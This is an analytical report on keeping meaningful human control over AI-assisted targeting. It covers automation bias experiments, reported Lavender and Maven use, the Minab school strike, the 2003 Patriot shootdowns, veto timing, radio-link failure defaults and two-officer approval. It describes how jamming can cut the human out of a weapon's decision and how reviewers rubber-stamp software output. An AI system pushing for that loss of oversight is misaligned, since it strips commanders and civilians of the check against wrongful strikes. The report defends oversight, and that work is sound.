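*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a crane because the screen labels it a launcher. They commit an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by not looking for a school bus because the software marked no people. The paper cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct matches has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so better software can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

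An officer with eight seconds to decide can read the label but can't check it. A long queue of cases has the same effect even without a deadline, because every extra minute on one vehicle leaves less time for the others.

Officers may also feel pressure to agree with the software. If an officer refuses to approve an attack on a real launcher and it later shoots down an aircraft, everyone will know who refused. An officer who approves an attack on a crane can at least say that the software identified it as a launcher. Sometimes procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues note that staff who follow such procedures are not showing automation bias. The fault lies with whoever wrote the procedures, and training the staff will not correct it.

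### Experiments with volunteers and cadets

In the most worrying experiments, volunteers changed their answers because a robot disagreed with them at random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed volunteers eight images, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Each image had a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteer said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot agree or disagree, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible.

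Each volunteer did this 12 times. When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 people online did so 67% of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72% of rounds in the laboratory and 65% online. After the robot disagreed, only 54% of final answers in the laboratory and 41% online were right.

These volunteers could not re-examine the symbol, which they had seen for less than a second. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been good at the task, and the online volunteers rated it as more capable than themselves. They were wrong to assume this without having seen its record. An officer in version B can look at the vehicle again, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the volunteers' task does not resemble military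 procedure.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to an officer's. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

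But changing an answer can improve it, so these rates alone do not measure bias. The volunteers also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they found that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

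The share of the AI's mistakes that the cadets caught was probably well below the 92% this seems to imply, because the 8% counts only cadets who abandoned a right answer. A cadet who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice would also have ended up wrong, and in version B would have approved the strike.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. If so, it doesn't show strong distrust of AI and is a poor guide to how often officers would refuse real launchers.

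In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, no participant who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly. Some wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. These self-reports are weak evidence about behaviour, because people can defer to a machine without noticing.

Experiments like these can show that people defer to machines and suggest what makes them defer more, but they can't show how often a trained officer would approve an attack on a crane. Officers have practice on their own equipment and colleagues to ask, which should help, but they also get tired and frightened, and their superiors want results. The advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong about half the time. Military software should be wrong much less often, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, that will make officers more likely to miss the errors that remain.

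### The reports about Lavender

Evidence from real operations is more relevant but harder to check. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an April 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the staff a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the target was male, before authorising a bombing.

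GZERO Media gives Lavender's error rate as 10% and cites The Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets. If both numbers are right and the error rate applies to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The reported check would have caught wrongly marked women but no wrongly marked men, however conscientiously the officer carried it out.

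The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). It called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence (The Conversation). In its full reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it added that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

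Others doubt parts of both accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds is probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, judges that the evidence suggests speed took priority over accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

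The military's reply and Abraham's report could both be partly true, since an army can require an independent check and its staff may still spend only 20 seconds on it. Settling the question would require records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they removed.

Lavender is a decision-support system, so people still planned and carried out the strikes. It is relevant to version B because the person approving has much the same job in both cases: noticing when software has proposed a wrong target. Staff who plan a strike on a house often have more time and more colleagues than an officer with a munition already in the air. If their checks became a formality, an armed force would need good evidence that the officer's checks would not.

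### Targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The US military has used AI more in its war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Its main system is Maven, decision-support software from Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff turn it into strikes. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude suggested hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

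Officials have insisted that people remain in charge. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions, and Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". These statements could all be true even if the humans approved everything on the list.

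The most detailed account of how the checks worked is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation of the missile strike on the school in Minab, southern Iran. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings at the site. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

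According to the same officials, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in that data, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound.

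The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself. People had classified the site as a military base, and others had years to correct the record. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

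The number of strikes does not prove that reviews were careless. A large military could assign 125 people to review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, with an hour for each target, and staff may have studied some targets for years. But the White House's total does not include the number of reviewers or the time they spent. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence.

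Strike results can't easily show whether human reviewers make a difference. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. But the US military keeps secret how many of its strikes the software assisted, so outsiders cannot tell what effect the software or its reviewers had.

### Planting false targets

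An armed force could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known false targets among the software's recommendations. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding fictional images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 20% of the planted errors, and the real errors are about as hard to spot, they will approve about 80 of the 100 wrong strikes.

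The overall share of recommendations that reviewers refuse is no substitute for this test, because the same share can describe very different reviewers:

| Errors among 1,000 recommendations | What reviewers refuse | Overall refusal rate | Catch rate | Wrong strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All 20 errors | 2% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 20 of the errors | 2% | 20% | 80 |
| 100 | 20 recommendations at random, including about 2 errors | 2% | 2% | 98 |

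A low refusal rate may simply mean that the software is good, and a high one may not mean that reviewers are judging well. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were errors, reviewers who refused half of all recommendations at random would catch about 50 errors but also reject about 450 of the 900 real targets.

The planted targets must resemble mistakes that the software makes. The reported 20-second check would catch nearly all the women that testers planted on a Lavender list, but almost none of the men who shared a name with a militant. For version B, testers might use truck-mounted cranes, abandoned launchers, and working launchers with a bus beside them.

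For planned strikes, testers could use the file of a former barracks that is now a school. If the recent satellite images never reach the reviewer, even an excellent one will approve the target. Testers should still count this as a failure, because the organisation would have bombed the school.

Small tests can mislead. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors might have a true catch rate from 44% to 97%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Planted errors also need to be rare, or reviewers will look harder than they normally would. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, a team must review 10,000 cases to see 100 planted errors.

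Running the test during a war is dangerous because a crew might receive an approved planted case and carry out the strike. The force would need an automatic block between approval and launch, and if the block failed, the strike could kill people at a place the testers had chosen because it was civilian. Until a force has shown that its block works, it would be safer to replay recorded cases in exercises, although the results will look somewhat better than normal performance.

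If reviewers reject wrong targets no more often than right ones, the commander should stop counting their approvals as a safeguard and treat the mission as version A.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Minimum review time.** A rule that nobody may approve a strike in less than, say, a minute would have ruled out the reported 20-second checks. But extra time helps only if the officer has something to check, and some officers will just wait for the timer to run out. Holbrook's volunteers could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and a more obscured aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. A force could set the minimum by giving officers the same recorded cases with 10, 30, 60 and 120 seconds to decide, and finding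 the point where more time stops increasing the share of errors they catch.

A ship's gun defending against missiles cannot wait a minute for approval. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that people cannot reason reflectively at the speed of such weapons. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave in case they become unable to decide about their own treatment. Commanders would work through slowed-down simulations and decide beforehand what the weapon may do. This suits missile defence at sea better than a search for targets over a town, because commanders can foresee most of the situations that arise in missile defence.

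With a cap on cases per person, a commander who wants more strikes has to find more reviewers instead of shortening the reviews. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of an American intelligence agency that analyses satellite images, has described a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss, according to the Greek-language Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. If each decision takes five minutes, that requires at least 84 people working without a break. The aircraft and robot experiments don't show what the cap should be, because they gave everyone ten or 12 cases. A force could set it by finding the point in a shift at which its officers start to miss more planted errors.

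**Having people judge before they see the machine's answer** is a popular proposal. The aircraft and robot experiments already did this, and Holbrook's volunteers still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so the order alone is not a reliable protection. It does leave a record of both answers, which a force can use to learn whether its officers' changes of mind are improvements. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the participants in that experiment were planning healthy meals.

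In version B the officer cannot judge independently in the ordinary way, because the munition contacts the officer only when it has found a match. Designers could make it also refer some vehicles that the software had rejected, so that the officer could not infer the software's answer from the request, but this would give the officer more cases to judge. Officers may also have already picked up the software's biases from working with it. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

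The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not prove that training made the difference. People were not randomly assigned to be cadets or civilians, and the cadets scored 77% during practice against 52% for the civilians. The cadets also knew more about AI, but knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues allowed for other differences, so lessons on AI may not be what protected the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn's results also raise the possibility of a short course doing harm by moving people from wary ignorance to overconfidence.

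The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when testing was still under way (4.6%), whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is another reason to give officers the software's test results. Practice with planted errors and immediate feedback seems more promising than general lessons about AI, though these experiments did not test such practice as a remedy.

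**Accountability.** The threat of blame can push an officer towards approving or refusing an attack. If officers must explain only their refusals, approving becomes easier. A fairer rule would require a short reason for either decision and protect officers who refuse in good faith. It should also apply to the people who set the pace of the work. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, holds the institution responsible. In the Minab case, the compressed schedule came from far above the staff who handled the file.

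Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without such checks, officers never learn which of their approvals were wrong. After Minab, Palantir added software that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The software may well prevent another such strike, but officers who know a program has checked the file may look at it less carefully, so the force should measure their catch rate again with the software running.

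## What the authoriser must be able to stop

Suppose the officer in version B notices that the "launcher" on the screen is a crane. That helps only if the officer can still prevent the strike. There are four ways to do so:

- **Refusing before release:** the officer declines to let the weapon attack. In version B the officer can do this at every match, but in version A only at launch.
- **Aborting an engagement under way:** the munition is already diving, and the officer orders it to pull up or to explode short of the target.
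- **Narrowing or redirecting the mission:** the officer learns that refugees are using the northern road, and restricts the search to the south or cuts the remaining engagements from three to one.
- **Switching the weapon off:** the officer ends all further attacks.

An officer who has a doubt about one road but cannot narrow the mission must either ignore the doubt or give up the whole search, and many will ignore it. Redirecting a munition needs more care than narrowing its mission, because in a new valley it may attack things that nobody considered before launch. Redirecting it is therefore a new authorisation, and the officer needs the same knowledge as for the first.

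Armed forces cannot easily add these powers later. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the forces have a system, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI already call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". But the officer must also be able to stop an attack when the system is behaving as its designers intended, such as when a munition has correctly found a launcher but would destroy it beside a school bus.

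### When silence means yes

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that attacks unless stopped will. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles and can work either way. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

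Whether a weapon needs approval to fire or fires unless a human stops it matters most when no human response arrives. An operator may be distracted, a radio may fail, or two officers may each think the other is dealing with the alert. A weapon that needs approval will then do nothing, and a real target may escape, while one that fires unless stopped can attack whatever its software has picked.

The choice of default when the authoriser does not respond in time depends on which mistake would do more harm. "No" is clearly the safer default for an attack on a launcher near a town, but if a missile is coming at a ship, a late response under that default could kill the crew. A commander can choose different defaults for the same weapon in different places.

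### Stopping in time

A veto works only if it takes effect before the weapon hits. The person must notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. The command must then reach the weapon and change what it does. The condition is

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(take effect) < *t*(impact)

Suppose version A has a working video link, and the munition will hit a vehicle 12 seconds after it begins its dive. The officer takes 2 seconds to notice the dive, 5 to see that a bus has stopped beside the vehicle and 3 to decide. The command takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition takes another half-second to turn away. The total is 11.5 seconds, so the munition turns away half a second before it would have hit the vehicle, and the bus is spared.

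That margin is too small to rely on. If the video reaches the screen one second late, the command fails. Even without a lag, the time people take varies. If the total follows a bell curve centred on 11.5 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, the command comes too late about 31% of the time.

There is no margin left if two munitions dive at once. Suppose the officer notices both in the first 2 seconds but must examine them one after the other, at 8 seconds each. The officer decides on the second after 18 seconds, and the command takes effect at 19.5 seconds, 7.5 seconds after the impact. An officer who faces *n* simultaneous attacks needs 3.5 + 8*n* seconds. With a minute's warning the officer could handle seven attacks, but with 12 seconds only one.

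Designers can give the officer more time by making the munition circle for another 20 seconds before it dives. They can also show the officer a countdown to the last moment at which a stop command will work. Both are easier for a slow munition hunting parked vehicles than for a gun firing at missiles. An armed force should measure the times with tired officers and realistic radio delays, to check that the veto works outside a quiet laboratory.

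### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The operators had at least some power to prevent both shootdowns.

On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The equipment sent the aircraft a coded radio query called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) and got no reply. A Patriot missile then destroyed the Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator.

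The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. If they had waited a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms.

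They also had little information to check the screen against. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded a second, unencrypted set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The inquiry thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

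The published accounts don't make clear whether the soldiers fired the missile or let the system fire it. The British summary says the crew launched it, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Either way, the crew followed the rules. US Central Command found that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and were not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

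The demand for a fast veto, which Sharkey blames for both shootdowns, explains only part of the Tornado case. The soldiers had a minute, five times as long as the officer in the example above, but they had no reason to use it and had learned not to.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley recounts that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Before this makeshift change, the system would fire unless someone stopped it.

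It failed on April 2, when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the Patriot missile then searched for a target with its own seeker and found an American F/A-18 that happened to be there. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

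The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different, official version: Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile, that each had grown more confident from the others' reports, and that the centre had ordered two launches. Both versions may describe the same order, because making a launcher ready amounted to firing it. If Hawley is right, commanders had given one order two meanings. A weapon should need separate commands for "get ready" and "fire", and the screen should show which one the operator is about to give.

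Hawley's wider complaint is that automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking the whole system out of that mode. In this report's terms, they could refuse, abort or switch off, but could hardly narrow what the system was doing. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, similarly finds that automation moved operators from active control to passive supervision. A general whom Hawley quotes described the result as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

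### After the missile has left

The Army's board of inquiry thought the officer in the F/A-18 case could still have stopped the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers this hindsight. The launch crew saw a ballistic missile on their screens and probably did not know that an American jet was in danger.

A more recent case shows that an organisation can be slow to react even when told of its mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. People decided to fire, but they relied on faulty identification equipment and data links. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

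A voice on the radio had called, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order at the end of those five minutes could not have helped either crew. People ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

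In American air-defence doctrine, "cease fire" means that a unit must stop firing but may let missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" means that it must also stop those missiles if it can. An officer who orders "cease fire" when "hold fire" is needed will therefore prevent new launches without stopping the missiles already in flight.

The timing example allows 3 seconds for a decision, on the assumption that one officer has the authority, hears the warning and knows the right command. If the officer must ask a superior, the time that takes should be added to the total.

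### When the radio link fails

A remote veto depends on a radio link, and an enemy has every reason to attack it. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the weapon does if the link fails. For a loitering munition the main options are:

| Default | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not protect the target | Version B turns into version A, and nobody can react to a bus |
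| Return | The force may recover the munition | The enemy can drive munitions away by jamming, or follow them to the launch site; some cannot land safely |
| Loiter without attacking | The link may come back | Fuel runs out, so the munition needs a second default |
| Self-deactivate | The munition makes no further attacks | The force loses the munition, and the wreck may fall on someone or leave explosives behind |

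Continuing is the worst choice for version B, because an enemy could then remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. A safer design would combine two of the other choices. The munition could circle for five minutes and, if the link did not return, fly to an empty field that staff had chosen beforehand and destroy itself there.

A target that the officer has already approved is a harder case. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft and vehicles from selecting and attacking new targets if they lost their communications link, but it let them attack targets an operator had already chosen. That is reasonable for a munition seconds from impact, but less so if the approval is 20 minutes old and traffic has since filled the road. An approval could expire after, say, 30 seconds unless the officer renewed it.

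The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces are reluctant to call off an attack whenever the link fails. Jamming is usually strongest close to the target. Suppose an operator is 10 kilometres from a vehicle with a jammer beside it, and the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power over open ground. Signal strength falls with the square of distance. Halfway to the vehicle, the drone receives the two signals equally strongly. One kilometre from the vehicle, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times as strong. Good radios can resist some of the jamming, but hills and buildings also block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

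The link therefore tends to fail in the final approach. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and loses contact 300 metres from its target must fly the last 15 seconds without its operator's control. If it breaks off the attack, a cheap jammer has saved the vehicle. So both armies have a strong reason to let software finish the attack.

If the drone only locks on to a vehicle that the operator has already marked, the operator loses only the power to abort during those 15 seconds. But the same pressure also encourages designers to let the drone search for targets itself. The Russian V2U can reportedly do this, and the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no control link.

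Besides using software, both armies counter jamming by flying drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The cable is heavy, can snag and limits the drone's range, but it lets the operator keep watching and abort the attack at any point before impact. Where a cable is practical, jamming is a weak argument for giving up control.

### The case against override

Giving people the power to stop a weapon can also lead to deaths, because they will sometimes stop it when it is attacking the right target. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight certain successes and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If nervous operators had aborted some of those interceptions, the missiles might have caused worse losses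 than the two aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, which he attributes to luck. He also warns that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, could overwhelm people who supervise too closely.

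An enemy who can imitate the operator's signal could use the override to stop a munition or send it somewhere else. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the American directive lists jamming, spoofing and cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. Codes can protect the link, but checking them takes time and they can be lost or stolen. Over a town, a false stop usually means a missed target, while a false approval may kill civilians, so designers could make it easier to stop an attack than to approve one, although a false stop could be just as deadly for a ship under attack.

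Some writers reject continuous oversight altogether. An article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a human "loop" implies supervision that even existing conventional weapons lack. It would instead emphasise the authoriser's judgement before launch, particularly as American forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026, as NDTV reported, goes further, suggesting that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

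Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two at a place someone has chosen. The munition in version A may fly for an hour before it selects a target. The longer and more widely a weapon searches, the less the comparison with a shell supports doing without an override.

Limits set beforehand can replace an override if people could not act in time to use one, the authoriser can foresee almost everything that might match the target profile while the weapon is active, and the weapon can keep within the limits without a link. A ship's gun over open water can meet these conditions, though its crew should still be able to switch it off between attacks. Version A over a town fails the first two, because an officer would often have time to intervene and nobody can foresee every vehicle beside the target.

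Patriot in 2003 had the short warning times that justify automation, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. With that much friendly traffic, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The Board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry found that Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles covered types used worldwide, and that the Army should have narrowed it to those Iraq was known to have. A narrower profile might have saved the Tornado without requiring anyone to react within a minute.

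### Freedom to refuse

An officer with a working stop button may still be afraid to press it. The launch officer Harold Hering lost his career for asking a question about his orders, though he had not refused any. If an army punished even a few officers for stopping attacks, the others would learn to let the software carry on.

Junior staff also need to be able to object. According to The War Zone, a senior officer blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that the crew did not press their captain hard enough. The investigators concluded that the captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. American carriers, like the one the cruiser was protecting, offer a better model, because even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may halt operations on seeing a danger. Hawley counts carrier decks among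 the few workplaces that stay reliable in complex and unpredictable conditions.

Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but that duty is too narrow for an authoriser. An officer who suspects that a vehicle identified as a launcher is really a crane can't prove that the strike would be unlawful, and has only seconds to decide. The officer needs a right to refuse when in doubt. Reviewers can ask for reasons afterwards, but they should judge the refusal by what the officer could see at the time, as courts do with a decision to attack. They should not punish an honest refusal, even if the vehicle turns out to have been a launcher.

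One objection is that armies depend on obedience, and that an officer who hesitates may get comrades killed. This objection is strongest in missile defence, but there a commander can settle most of the decision beforehand and leave the operator to stop only clear mistakes. It is weaker for a munition hunting launchers, because a refusal usually means someone must look again. Armed forces can also test officers with recorded cases and move those who refuse too many real targets to other work without treating them as disobedient.

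An officer can refuse to authorise a strike without being punished, but a commander who thinks the refusal is mistaken can still order the strike. The commander then becomes the authoriser and needs the same evidence and time to decide.

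## When a second authoriser helps

An armed force could make a refusal harder to overrule by having version B send every match to two officers and letting the munition attack only if both approve. How much the second officer helps depends on what they are there to prevent.

An officer might deliberately misuse the weapon, for instance by sending it after a personal enemy. If one officer in 1,000 would do this and the force pairs officers at random, the chance that both members of a pair would do it is one in a million. The second officer can prevent misuse without being good at judging targets, because they only have to recognise a strike that nobody ordered and refuse to take part, as in the nuclear procedures. Two people can still conspire. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004).

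The other danger is an honest mistake. If a careful officer mistakes a crane for a launcher, a second careful officer looking at the same picture may do the same.

### What a second veto catches and costs

Suppose each officer misses a wrong target with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In practice their mistakes tend to coincide. The correlation *r* measures how strongly, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both officers always miss the same targets. For two officers who each miss with probability *p*,

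P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If each officer has a probability *p* = 0.2 of missing an error, the probability that both miss it is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. This gives 12% at *r* = 0.5 and 20% at *r* = 1, where the second officer catches nothing that the first has missed.

A second veto also stops more good strikes. If each officer wrongly refuses 5% of them, two independent officers refuse 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Correlation reduces this figure too, because the officers more often refuse the same strikes. Suppose the munition's software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong:

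| Who must approve | Wrong strikes approved | Good strikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20 | 45 |
| Two officers, *r* = 0 | 4 | 88 |
| Two officers, *r* = 0.5 | 12 | 66 |
| Two officers, *r* = 1 | 20 | 45 |

Two independent officers prevent 16 more wrong strikes than one officer but refuse about 43 more good ones, which is fewer than three for each wrong strike prevented. If better software proposes only 10 wrong targets in 1,000, they prevent 1.6 more wrong strikes and refuse 47 more good ones, or about 29 for each wrong strike prevented. A second approval therefore becomes harder to justify as software improves, unless refusing a good strike does little harm.

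One way to reduce the drawback of a second authoriser is to look again at the targets the two officers dispute. Two independent officers would disagree about 32 of the 100 wrong targets and about 86 of the 900 good ones. About 27% of the disputed targets would be wrong, compared with 10% of all targets, so a commander with one reconnaissance drone to spare should send it to a disputed target.

### Why two people make the same mistake

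If both officers use the same screen, neither can see what it doesn't show. Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong targets look right to anyone who sees the munition's video, perhaps because a tree hides the crane's hook. Each officer also misses 10 of the other 90, independently of the other officer. Each then misses 20 in all, as before, but both miss the 10 that nobody could spot and about one more, so there are about 11 wrong strikes instead of 4. Adding more officers at the same screen would not bring the number below 10.

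A shared machine label can also mislead both officers. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people resist automation bias better in pairs, and Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. In a flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it failed to report six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right.

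On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If partners had erred independently at these rates, each pair would have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 false instructions.

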